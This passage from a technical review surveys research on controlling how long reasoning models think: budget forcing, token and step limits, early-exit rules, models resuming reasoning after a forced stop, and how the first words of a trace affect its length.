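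Muennighoff and colleagues tested the method on s1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that they fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Forced continuations raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more correct answers out of 30. Accuracy had levelled off by six continuations, and blocking the end of the reasoning too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

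### Forcing and blocking with token scores

Both operations can work through the scores that the model gives to each token. Let $e$ be the end-of-thinking token. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *T²PO*, force a stop by overwriting every score $z_v$:

$$z'_v=\begin{cases}+\infty & \text{if } v=e\\ -\infty & \text{if } v\neq e\end{cases}$$

The end-of-thinking token then has a probability of 1. An infinite $z_e$ would make the softmax divide infinity by infinity, so the software can keep $z_e$ finite and set only the other scores to minus infinity. It can also skip the calculation and append the token directly.

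To block a stop, the program sets only $z_e$ to minus infinity. The other tokens then share the probability that $e$ had:

$$P'(v)=\frac{P(v)}{1-P(e)}\qquad (v\neq e)$$

Suppose the end-of-thinking token has a probability of 0.95 and "But" has 0.01. After the block, "But" has 0.20. Blocking therefore makes the model continue with a token that was very unlikely a moment earlier, and this may be why it helps to add a word as well. Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the end twice per question and compared different words. The table gives accuracy in percent on AIME, on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and on GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions):

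| After blocking the end | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no blocking) | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| add nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| add "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| add "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| add "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Blocking alone lowered accuracy on two of the three sets. "Wait" did better than "Hmm" by only one AIME question, which is little evidence that "Wait" is special. Each figure also comes from a single run at temperature 0.

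### Token limits, step limits and forced stops

An obvious alternative is to state the limit in the prompt. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a version of their model on prompts such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens", each paired with a trace of suitable length. They then tested it on AIME with and without a forced stop at the limit:

| Limit in the prompt | Tokens, limit not enforced | Accuracy | Tokens, forced stop | Accuracy |
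|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7,939 | 26.7% | 1,024 | 3.3% |
| 2,048 | 7,158 | 30.0% | 2,048 | 30.0% |
| 4,096 | 8,263 | 33.3% | 4,031 | 33.3% |
| 8,192 | 7,108 | 33.3% | 5,664 | 33.3% |
| 16,384 | 7,500 | 40.0% | 6,330 | 40.0% |

The model wrote between 7,000 and 8,300 tokens whatever length the prompt specified. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute this to the model being unable to count its own tokens. Forcing the model to stop kept its average reasoning length within every limit. A limit of 1,024 tokens greatly reduced accuracy, but a limit of 2,048 removed 71% of the reasoning without changing accuracy.

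They also tried limiting the number of steps, which might be easier for the model to follow. They split the training traces at blank lines and put a countdown marker before each step, such as "64 steps left". At first the model often didn't stop at the limit, and sometimes counted down past zero to "-1 steps left". They then had the software force a stop when the count reached zero.

| Step limit | Steps, not enforced | Tokens | Steps, forced stop | Tokens per step | Tokens |
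|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 123 | 7,252 | 16 | 96 | 1,517 |
| 32 | 90 | 6,277 | 32 | 94 | 2,963 |
| 64 | 80 | 5,396 | 59 | 80 | 4,636 |
| 128 | 82 | 5,552 | 78 | 70 | 5,409 |
| 256 | 136 | 7,551 | 136 | 56 | 7,551 |

The markers let the software count steps, but without enforcement, the model used nearly as many tokens with a limit of 16 steps as with a limit of 256.

Enforcement reduced token use, but by less than the step counts suggest. Sixteen steps of 56 tokens would come to about 900 tokens, but the model wrote longer steps and used 1,517. Because steps have no fixed length, limiting their number only loosely limits the number of tokens. The same presumably applies to any boundary token that the model places itself, including StreamingThinker's unit-end token. Each marker also uses about six tokens, which these counts leave out.

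To compare methods, Muennighoff and colleagues define *control* as the share of settings in which the average trace stays within its limits:

| Method | Control | Best AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 56.7% |
| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | 40.0% |
| Token limit and forced stop | 100% | 40.0% |
| Step limit in the prompt | 60% | 36.7% |
| Step limit and forced stop | 100% | 36.7% |
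| Prompt asking for short or long thinking | 50% | 36.7% |
| Resampling until the trace is short enough | 100% | 40.0% |

The 40% for token limits overstates how well the model followed them. It met the two largest limits only because they were at or above the length it wrote anyway. The figures in the accuracy column are also not directly comparable, since the token and step methods used models with different training, and only budget forcing could extend a trace.

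The prompt for short thinking, which asked the model not to spend excessive time double-checking, lengthened the reasoning on AIME. The average trace grew from 6,109 tokens to 8,033, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. On MATH-500, the same prompt shortened the reasoning from 3,298 tokens to 2,537.

Resampling takes too many attempts to be practical, averaging 655 per question at the tightest limit of 3,500 tokens. Accuracy fell as the limit became looser. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model tends to produce short traces when it starts with the right approach, while long traces contain mistakes and backtracking. If so, a trace is short partly because the model is already succeeding, and cutting a long trace short won't fix its reasoning.

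### How far "Wait" can take a model

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, kept adding "Wait" well past the point where Muennighoff and colleagues stopped. They tested three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy first rose with the length of the reasoning and then fell. In the case they describe in most detail, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% by 15,980 tokens.

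They explain the rise and fall with a simple model of chance. Suppose the model's answers are numbers with a normal distribution, and the reward is a bell curve around the right value. Let $d$ be the distance between the centres of the two curves and $s$ the sum of their variances. The expected reward is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2s}\right)$$

This is largest at $s=d^2$. If the typical answer is far off, spreading the answers out brings more of them near the right value. Past the maximum, or if the typical answer is already right, more spread leaves fewer answers near the right value. Accuracy could therefore rise for a while without any improvement in the reasoning.

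Ghosal and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became more varied as they added "Wait", and that the variation rose steeply where accuracy dropped. This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it. The smooth reward curve describes maths problems poorly, because an answer of 276 gets no reward when the right answer is 275. Repetitive loops could also cause both the varied answers and the drop in accuracy.

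They recommend dividing the tokens among several independent traces and taking the most common answer. With 16,000 tokens, this was up to 22% more accurate than one extended trace. Muennighoff and colleagues had reported that majority voting could not match their method, but they compared s1-32B with votes from the original Qwen model, before its fine-tuning on reasoning. When they later applied voting to their own model, its accuracy rose further.

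Some of the gain from "Wait" depends on how the experimenters score the answers. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) made a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model continue reasoning up to three times. When they accepted only answers in the required format, "Wait" lowered the model's accuracy on a cleaned-up GSM8K from 66.0% to 62.9%. When a second model also judged the answers that the format check couldn't read, "Wait" raised accuracy from 78.1% to 80.1%. The extra reasoning had made the model less likely to put its answer in the required box.

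Their main aim was to replace "Wait" with something better. They added a new token to the vocabulary and trained only its embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, leaving all the other weights fixed. The embedding started as a copy of the one for "Wait". Reinforcement learning then adjusted it to produce more correct and properly formatted answers after a forced continuation. These are the results with the more lenient scoring:

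| Model and test | No forcing | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.1% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 88.8% | 91.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.4% | 84.9% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 46.1% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 38.4% | 41.3% |

The learned token clearly beats "Wait" on school maths. On AIME it makes almost no difference for the two Qwen models, although it helps the Llama model. In most cases, a written instruction to "Critique your previous step and try again" did no better than no intervention. Training one vector takes about five days on eight GPUs, and each model needs its own.

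Very long traces also require a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the length because the model attends to everything it has written. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) put a boundary after about every 8,000 tokens, even if it falls in the middle of a calculation. At each boundary, the software clears the context and restarts the model with the question and the last few thousand tokens. With reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to carry forward what it needed. Its accuracy kept improving beyond the 24,000 tokens it had trained with, where models with ordinary long traces levelled off.

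### Telling the model how much is left

A model that can't count its tokens might still keep to a limit if reminded of it. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states the budget in the prompt and adds eight special tokens to the vocabulary, each standing for a fraction of the budget. The software inserts these reminders an eighth of the budget apart, so with a budget of 2,000 tokens, one appears every 250 tokens.

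Using fractions keeps the number of special tokens the same for any budget. Numbered reminders every 50 tokens would require 200 different special tokens to cover a budget of 10,000. Wen and colleagues found that reminders every 50 tokens gave lower accuracy than reminders every 250, which did worse than the eight fractions. Frequent reminders may interfere with the reasoning.

The model has to learn what the reminders mean. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned distilled Qwen models on 41,000 examples that contained the tokens, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that includes length. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, which used a 6,000-token budget, 47.0% of MATH-500 responses ended naturally within a 2,000-token budget. After further training with tighter budgets, the share rose to 79.8%. With a 4,000-token budget, the final share was 95.4%.

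Accuracy at a budget of 2,000 tokens rose much less over the same training, from 79.6% to 81.6%. The software cuts off any trace that reaches the limit and asks for an answer, so even a model that ignores the reminders can still answer. Averaged over budgets on MATH-500 and a set of easier competition problems, the method beat the original models by 4.2%. It made little difference on AIME 2024, where the smaller model scored 28.9% with 10,000 tokens both before and after. Wen and colleagues suggest that these problems need long reasoning and that a model can't compress it just because it knows the limit.

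### What an unfinished trace costs

A limit on the whole output is harsher than budget forcing, because the reasoning can use up the tokens that the answer needs. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured this with Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. With 512 tokens for reasoning and answer together, 37.4% of the responses finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the 62.6% that the limit cut off, 31.8% were correct. Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how often each case occurs:

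$$0.374\times 99.0\%+0.626\times 31.8\%=37.0\%+19.9\%=56.9\%$$

With reasoning turned off, the same model scored 93.1% under the same limit and used a third as many tokens.

The questions that the model finished are probably easier, which would explain some of the gap between 99.0% and 31.8%, but not most of it. Even if the model with reasoning off got all the finished questions right, to reach 93.1% overall it must also have solved at least (93.1 − 37.4) / 62.6, or 89%, of the questions it couldn't finish within the limit with reasoning on.

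The 31.8% depends on a generous scoring rule. Instead of forcing the model to answer after a cut, Nie and colleagues used a program that looked for an answer in the unfinished text and, if it found none, took the last number. Without such rules, overall accuracy at 512 tokens would have been below 6%.

The weighted average also gives the point at which reasoning starts to pay. Let $F$ be the share of responses that finish, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_t$ the accuracies of complete and truncated ones, and $A$ the accuracy with reasoning off. The two modes are equal when

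$$F=\frac{A-\alpha_t}{\alpha_c-\alpha_t}=\frac{93.1-31.8}{99.0-31.8}\approx 0.91$$

So if the accuracies stayed the same, about nine in ten responses would have to finish. In the experiment, reasoning caught up with the no-reasoning setting at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where it used an average of 744 tokens compared with 153.

Larger models can do worse under a tight token limit because their reasoning traces are longer. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B finished only 0.7% of its responses within 512 tokens and scored 18.4%, compared with 95.5% with reasoning off. On harder problems, reasoning needs a higher token limit before it improves scores. On MATH-500, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 13.6 points at a limit of 2,048 tokens and raised it by 2.4 points at 4,096.

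Reasoning that stops halfway can also be worse than none in much larger models. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on competition maths. They measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then allowed it 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that. At 50%, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with ordinary reasoning and 53% when prompted to answer directly. At 30%, the scores were 7% and 47%. Grok 4.1 lost little accuracy and still scored 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens.

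They suggest that an unfinished chain misleads the model, for instance by leaving it with premises but no conclusion. Their experiment can't separate this possibility from the simpler problem that Nie and colleagues describe, since they mention no separate allowance for the answer. The limits are also relative to each kind of response, so 50% is far fewer tokens for a direct answer than for a long trace. The comparison is stronger evidence that a tight output limit is harmful than that partial reasoning is misleading.

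Cutting the reasoning short reduced accuracy less when the model reasoned in code than when it reasoned in prose. With half its usual tokens, Gemini 3 Flash scored 47% when it reasoned only in code and 0% when it reasoned only in written comments. Su and colleagues think this is because a partial program still conveys the method, while half a sentence may not.

Nie and colleagues tested a separate token allowance for the answer. If the limit cuts off the reasoning, their program passes the unfinished trace to the same model with reasoning turned off, and the model answers from that trace. On 106 hard MATH-500 problems, all with traces cut at 1,024 tokens, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 35.8%, so the partial traces evidently contained much useful reasoning. On the full set, the separate allowance raised accuracy by 12.2 points with 2,048 tokens for reasoning and by 2.2 points with 4,096, where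 far fewer traces were cut off.

### When stopping early does no harm

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, let a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model finish its reasoning on MATH-500, using an average of 2,391 tokens per problem. They then cut each trace short and added a sentence to the effect that the model had enough information to answer. With the first 75% of the trace, the model still solved over 90% of the problems it had originally got right. With the first half, it solved about three quarters of them, and with the first quarter, nearly half. Some answers that had been wrong became right.

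Cutting each trace at a percentage of its length is a much gentler test than a fixed limit. A cut at 75% still leaves a hard problem with a longer trace than an easy one, whereas a limit of 512 tokens removes most of the reasoning from the hard problem and none from the easy one. Han and colleagues' rule requires the length of the complete trace, so it can't be applied while the model is still reasoning. They use it to make shorter training examples instead.

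Some studies also report that a forced stop makes a model more accurate. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. One test, HiToM, has questions about nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another thinks. Qwen3-8B scored 0.481 on it with reasoning on and 0.558 with reasoning off. It scored 0.706 when the program inserted the end-of-thinking token after 1,500 tokens.

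Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning harms performance on such tasks, but they capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which may account for much of the result. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about the length of 2,048 tokens of English, so many of these responses probably reached the limit before giving an answer. If so, forcing the reasoning to stop at 1,500 tokens would help mainly by leaving about 500 tokens for the answer. The limit does not as easily explain the gain over no reasoning at all, which suggests that a moderate amount of reasoning was useful.

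The best limit also varied by task, so a limit chosen on one task may be wrong for another. For Qwen3-32B, the best limit was 2,000 tokens on HiToM and 1,000 on a test built from conversations, where it raised the score only from 0.714 to 0.728.

These results conflict mostly because the studies differed in what the trace contained at the cut and in whether the model could still answer afterwards. Han and colleagues often cut the trace after the model had done the essential work, and they always asked it for an answer. The 512-token limit in *The Coupling Tax* usually cut the trace before the work was done and left no room for an answer. The *ROM* experiments isolate the first difference, since their results depended almost entirely on where the program cut the trace.

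How well the model does without reasoning also matters. Qwen3-8B can answer most GSM8K questions directly, so a direct answer is a very good alternative to a truncated trace. On problems that the model can't answer directly, half a trace may well be better than none. Training on cut-off traces, as was done for Nemotron, probably helps too. A model without this training may also resume reasoning in its answer. When Muennighoff and colleagues enforced the limit of 16 steps, the average answer grew from 665 tokens to 1,111.

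### Stopping when the answer looks settled

*Early exit* tries to find the right moment for each question. Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, interrupt the reasoning every 1,000 tokens and have the model write a provisional answer. The certainty of an answer with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ is the probability of its least certain token:

$$c=\min_{i}\;P(t_i\mid \text{question, trace, } t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

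If the model writes 275 one digit at a time, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60, the certainty is 0.60, the lowest of the three. An average would hide the last digit's low probability, and one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. The program stops the reasoning if the certainty reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it discards the provisional answer and lets the model continue.

Nogueira and colleagues saved complete traces for the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, with 64 runs per model, and calculated where each threshold would have stopped them, so every threshold was applied to the same reasoning. A distilled 14-billion-parameter model solved an average of 14.31 problems with up to 32,000 tokens, 13.98 with a threshold of 0.99, and 13.41 with a threshold of 0.96.

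At the strict threshold, the loss is small and the saving is modest. The runs save over two million tokens in total, or somewhat more than 1,000 per question. Lower thresholds save more tokens but lose more answers.

High certainty also doesn't prove that an answer is right. Average certainty kept rising toward 1 as the traces grew, even after accuracy had levelled off, so certainty was rising for wrong answers as well. The score is still useful for deciding when to give no answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model improved from 14.3 points to 17.3 when it could abstain at low certainty, with one point given for a right answer and one deducted for a wrong one.

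In *T²PO*, Wang and colleagues avoid the provisional answers. They compute an uncertainty signal $M_t$ at every token from the model's next-token probabilities, and force a stop when it has almost stopped changing:

$$\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\bigl|M_{t-i}-M_{t-i-1}\bigr|<\varepsilon$$

The rule uses an average over the last $N+1$ tokens, so one odd word can't trigger it, and it applies only after a minimum length. It is used while training agents that shop or search over several turns, where the model should act instead of deliberating further. The rule detects steady uncertainty, which isn't necessarily low. A stuck model might also produce a steady signal, and stopping it saves tokens but won't produce a good answer.

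A third approach is to stop when two consecutive answers match. Nie and colleagues can give the separate answer described above back to the model as a hint and have it reason again, for up to three rounds. On the 106 hard MATH-500 problems, this raised accuracy from 35.8% to 42.5%. On GSM8K it was no better than a single round (90.9% versus 91.4%) and used about 40% more tokens. Agreement between these answers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent traces, because the model is given its previous answer in each new round.

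### Effort levels and hard limits

Users of commercial models often can't insert tokens, so they depend on the provider's settings. In early 2025, OpenAI's API had a reasoning-effort setting with three levels (low, medium and high). Muennighoff and colleagues noted that the documentation said only that lower effort "can" lead to faster responses and fewer reasoning tokens. They inferred that OpenAI could not guarantee a length, and guessed that the setting might just change the prompt. In OpenAI's later gpt-oss models, the setting does work through the prompt.

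An effort level shifts how much a model tends to write, but the length still varies with the question. A hard limit, such as the one for Nemotron 3 Ultra, caps the length of the reasoning on every question but may cut it off before the model finishes a difficult one. Someone who has to meet a deadline needs the hard limit, preferably with tokens set aside for the answer.

More reasoning effort doesn't always give better answers. Gong and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 on the HiToM benchmark at the lowest effort setting and 0.693 at the highest. The setting made hardly any difference on their two easier tests. If their output limit also counted o3's hidden reasoning, high effort may have left less room for the answer.

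## When the model keeps reasoning after a forced stop

A forced stop works only if the model starts answering after the program inserts the end-of-thinking token. Sometimes the model keeps reasoning in the space meant for its answer, writes a second end-of-thinking token, and only then answers. Koh and colleagues call this *spurious termination*.

In one example, the model has to add up the proper divisors of 284 (those smaller than 284), and then do the same for the result. The first sum is 220 and the second is 284, so the answer is 284. Without interruption, the model reasoned for 2,116 tokens and then wrote a 371-token answer. When an early-exit program stopped the reasoning after 1,090 tokens, the model had just reached 284. It continued with "Wait a second, that's interesting", rechecked both sums, put 284 in a box, closed its reasoning again and wrote out the solution. All this took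 760 tokens. The program had stopped the reasoning 1,026 tokens early, but the whole response was only 637 tokens shorter.

### How often it happens

Koh and colleagues tested four models on 2,087 questions from GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and AMC, a maths competition easier than AIME. They used two early-exit methods that prompt the model for trial answers as it reasons. DEER stops the reasoning when the model is confident enough in a trial answer, and DynaSoR stops it when three trial answers in a row agree. The program inserts the end-of-thinking token when either method stops the reasoning or when the reasoning reaches a token limit.

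Their main measure is the *regeneration rate*, the share of responses in which the model later writes another end-of-thinking token:

$$\text{regeneration rate}=\frac{N_{\text{regen}}}{N}\times 100\%$$

These are the averages over the five test sets:

| Model | DEER | DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

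Size alone can't explain the spread, since the two 14-billion-parameter models differ so much. Koh and colleagues suspect that training matters too.

The averages give the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 1,319 GSM8K problems, where regeneration is much rarer. R1-Qwen-14B with DEER regenerated the token on 8.5% of all questions pooled together.

Regeneration never happened when the model had ended its reasoning by itself, and it became more common as the program cut more of the reasoning. For R1-Qwen-14B with DEER on MATH-500, the regeneration rate was low when the program cut less than a fifth of the reasoning and about 40% when it cut more than nine tenths.

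The regeneration rate doesn't include answers in which the model reasons until it hits the token limit, because it never writes the second token in them. With DEER, R1-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait" in 219 of its answers. It regenerated the token in 165 of these, finished without it in 13, and hit the limit in 41. R1-Qwen-1.5B wrote "Wait" in 29 answers and never regenerated the token, but 20 of those answers hit the limit. Its regeneration rate is therefore low partly because answers that hit the limit don't count as regenerations.

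The longer answers use up much of what early exit saves. With DEER, R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning was 22% shorter on average, but reasoning and answer together were only 4% shorter. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 44% and 9%. The true savings may be slightly larger, since the early-exit runs had a separate token allowance for the answer and could run longer than the uninterrupted ones.

### Signs that the extra text is reasoning

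To check whether the long answers were just wordy explanations, Koh and colleagues split each affected answer at the last end-of-thinking token and compared the two parts.

In 168 affected responses from R1-Qwen-14B with DEER, the length of the first part correlated with the number of reasoning tokens the early exit saved (0.67). The length of the second part correlated with the length of the answer the model gave without an early exit (0.71). The first part thus resembles the missing reasoning, and the second resembles an ordinary answer. Both correlations may be partly due to pooling easy and hard test sets, since hard problems tend to make every part of a response longer.

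The wording is more direct evidence. The median number of times "Wait" appeared in the first part was 22 on AIME, while the median for the second part was zero on every test set.

Boxed answers also tend to appear at the end of reasoning, as expected. In uninterrupted traces on MATH-500, R1-Qwen-14B closed its reasoning right after a boxed answer 78% of the time. In the affected responses, a boxed answer never came right before the inserted token, but one came right before the regenerated token 93% of the time.

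### Raising attention to the inserted token

Koh and colleagues suspected that the model gives the inserted token too little attention, so they increased it artificially. They call this *exit-token attention biasing*. Let $s_{i,j}$ be the score that determines how much attention token $i$ pays to an earlier token $j$, and let $I$ be the position of the inserted token. For every token of the answer, in every layer, they add a constant $\alpha$ to one score:

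$$\tilde s_{i,I}=s_{i,I}+\alpha\qquad\text{for all } i>I$$

The softmax then turns the scores into weights, so adding $\alpha$ multiplies the inserted token's weight, relative to the others, by $e^{\alpha}$, which is about 55 for $\alpha=4$. A token that had 0.1% of the attention would then have about 5%.

With $\alpha=4$, R1-Qwen-14B's average regeneration rate under DEER fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and its answers shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667. Negative values of $\alpha$ often had the opposite effect. At $\alpha=8$, generation became unstable.

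Extra attention to any token might have disrupted the continued reasoning, so they also tried the bias on three other tokens. Applying it to the opening think tag, or to the token ten places before the inserted one, produced no clear improvement. Applying it to the token just before the inserted one, usually formatting, made the model regenerate more often and give longer answers. These controls are good evidence that attention to the inserted token itself affects whether the model stops.

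Attention explains less of QwQ-32B's behaviour. The bias only lowered its rate under DEER from 33.9% to 28.0%. When it started from an empty pair of think tags, QwQ-32B wrote another end-of-thinking token in 60.3% of responses, compared with at most 3.4% for the other models. Koh and colleagues attribute this mostly to a habit learned in training.

### What the bias costs

The next table covers only the questions on which R1-Qwen-14B had regenerated the token under DEER, without and then with the bias at $\alpha=4$:

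| Test set | Questions | Accuracy | Average answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 99 | 91.9% → 79.8% | 1,678 → 777 |
| GSM8K | 44 | 84.1% → 68.2% | 1,042 → 442 |
| GPQA Diamond | 18 | 77.8% → 72.2% | 1,489 → 783 |
| AMC | 9 | 100% → 100% | 1,485 → 1,288 |
| AIME 2024 | 8 | 50.0% → 50.0% | 5,668 → 1,353 |

On MATH-500, the answers became less than half as long, but the model got 12 fewer right among the 99 questions where it had kept reasoning. This substantial loss doesn't show in the overall accuracy, which hardly changed (87.4% to 87.6%) because the model got 13 more right among the other 401.

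Koh and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to stopping too early. The continued reasoning had partly made up for what the program removed, until the bias suppressed it. The results fit this explanation. With the bias, R1-Qwen-14B's average accuracy fell from 74.0% to 70.0% under DynaSoR, which cuts more of the trace, but rose from 73.3% to 75.1% under DEER.

Lost reasoning may not account for all 12 questions. In one published example, the model had answered correctly after a spurious termination, but with the bias it repeated "Wait, let me continue" until it reached the token limit. Other answers changed between right and wrong only because the model did or didn't box the result. Koh and colleagues sort such changes into types but don't count them, so the size of the effect from lost reasoning is uncertain.

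### Simpler ways to end the reasoning

The bias requires changes to the attention computation, which common software for running models doesn't support. Koh and colleagues also tried changing only the tokens, again on R1-Qwen-14B with DEER:

| Change | Accuracy | Regeneration rate | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.3% | 16.3% | 1,252 |
| attention bias, $\alpha=4$ | 75.1% | 3.8% | 667 |
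| insert the end-of-thinking token twice | 73.3% | 4.4% | 761 |
| add a sentence announcing the final answer before the token | 74.6% | 0.1% | 444 |
| start a boxed answer after the token | 74.2% | 1.6% | 136 |
| forbid a second end-of-thinking token | 69.4% | 0.0% | 2,189 |

The announcing sentence looks like the best general choice. It nearly eliminated regeneration without lowering average accuracy, and unlike the box, it doesn't depend on the format of the answer. Forbidding the second token brought the regeneration rate to zero by definition, but the answers became much longer and less accurate, so a low rate doesn't prove that the model has stopped reasoning.

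Training can also fix the problem. Nvidia saw it earlier in the model described in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025). With short reasoning budgets, the model often wrote the closing tag again after a forced stop, and it wrote longer answers to compensate for the missing reasoning. Both effects disappeared after Nvidia added truncated reasoning traces to the training data. Nvidia's software also waits up to 500 tokens past the budget for a line break before inserting the tag, so the model can usually finish its sentence. A small share of truncated examples may be enough. For a later model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports truncating 3% of the reasoning traces at random.

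### Was the extra reasoning needed?

DEER's trial answers help separate needless reasoning from useful work because they show whether the model already had the right answer when the program stopped it. On MATH-500, QwQ-32B's trial answer was wrong in 111 of 443 early exits, and the model regenerated the token after 77% of these. The rate after correct trial answers works out to about 35%, so the model continued more often when its trial answer was wrong. But because most trial answers were correct, more than half of the continuations came after a correct one.

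Models also often reason past the answer when nobody interrupts them. *Concise-9B* (2026) finds the point in each trace after which a forced stop would always have produced the model's final answer. About two thirds of the reasoning tokens in correct traces came after that point, compared with 59% in wrong traces. These tokens are wasted only in hindsight, though, since a check that changes nothing in one trace might catch an error in another.

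Two studies of models told to skip reasoning give more support to the view that the extra work is useful. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) filled in the reasoning phase with a sentence saying that the model had finished thinking, then closed it. Qwen3-32B still reasoned on 2% of GSM8K problems, 17% of MATH-500 and 60% of AIME. On the GSM8K problems where it did so, of which there were only 30, it was as accurate as with full reasoning (93.3%) and used an average of 735 tokens instead of 4,104.

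Zhu and colleagues then tried to suppress the reasoning by blocking the model's attention to the question while it answered. This worked on a minority of the problems, and many of the resulting answers were wrong. Of the 47 GSM8K problems where it worked on QwQ-32B, the model got only 16 right. The researchers take this as a sign that the reasoning was often necessary, but a model that can't refer back to the question would probably make more mistakes anyway.

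Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When to Continue Thinking*, sampled 256 attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. Models solved 86.4% of questions with normal reasoning and 85.0% with a similar sentence in place of the reasoning. Without the attempts in which the model had reasoned anyway, the 85.0% fell to 75.0%. Counting fewer attempts lowers this kind of score by itself, so the ten-point drop somewhat overstates how much the reasoning contributed. Zhang and colleagues also found cases where the model kept reasoning on an easy question and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

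The evidence therefore supports suppressing the continuation only when the early-exit rule has chosen a good stopping point. If the rule stops the model too early, spurious termination uses extra tokens but lets the model correct some answers that would otherwise be wrong.

### Inserting a boundary token and creating a boundary

Koh and colleagues' models had all learned to write the end-of-thinking token and then answer. But in their training, the token would normally have followed finished reasoning, often with a boxed answer just before it. When a program inserts the token in the middle of a calculation, the text that usually precedes it is missing. This may be why the announcing sentence works so well, and why Nvidia's models needed examples of reasoning that stops abruptly. Whether the token ends the reasoning depends on the surrounding text and the model's training.

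No one has reported testing this with StreamingThinker's unit-end tokens. Tong and colleagues count these tokens to check the format of their training data, which doesn't show how the model would respond if a program inserted one. In normal use the model writes the tokens itself, and the absence of regeneration after natural stops suggests that those tokens are probably dependable.

If a developer inserted a unit-end token to cut short an overlong note, the model might finish that note inside the next unit. It would then either neglect the new sentence or write an extra unit-end token, which would disrupt the count that controls how much input it receives. A simple test would be to insert the token halfway through a calculation, such as the total in the popcorn problem, and see whether the next unit deals with the next sentence or completes the sum.

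## How the first words set length and style

Stopping a trace halfway is risky, so it would be useful to influence its length from the start, for example by choosing the first word. Reasoning models begin with only a handful of words, and some of these lead to much longer traces than others. Starting with the same few words also makes style hard to control, because a model asked to reason in Spanish often still begins with "Okay".

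### Openings and length

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, compared the 100 shortest and 100 longest responses that R1-Qwen-7B gave on MATH-500. The short ones averaged 263 tokens and mostly began with "To" or "First". The long ones averaged 24,389 tokens and began with "Okay" or "Alright".

This could just mean that the model opens differently on harder problems. They therefore put "To" after the opening think tag on every question in four sets of maths, science and programming problems. Responses became 5.4 times shorter for R1-Qwen-7B and 3.3 times shorter for R1-Qwen-32B, but the models kept only 60% and 68% of their accuracy. The models also reasoned straight through each problem, without their usual planning and repeated checks.

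In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu and colleagues studied three models distilled from R1. "Okay", "Alright", "To" and "First" opened at least 92% of their traces on GSM8K and nearly all of them on three other test sets. They then forced traces to begin with each of the four words. The table gives accuracy and the average number of reasoning tokens after the first 50:

| Model and test | "Okay" or "Alright" | "To" or "First" |
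|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 88.5% (1,609) | 82.8% (118) |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 95.0% (1,139) | 92.0% (120) |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 88.5% (1,504) | 71.3% (108) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | 78.0% (3,503) | 66.5% (354) |
| Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 88.3% (2,960) | 75.8% (333) |
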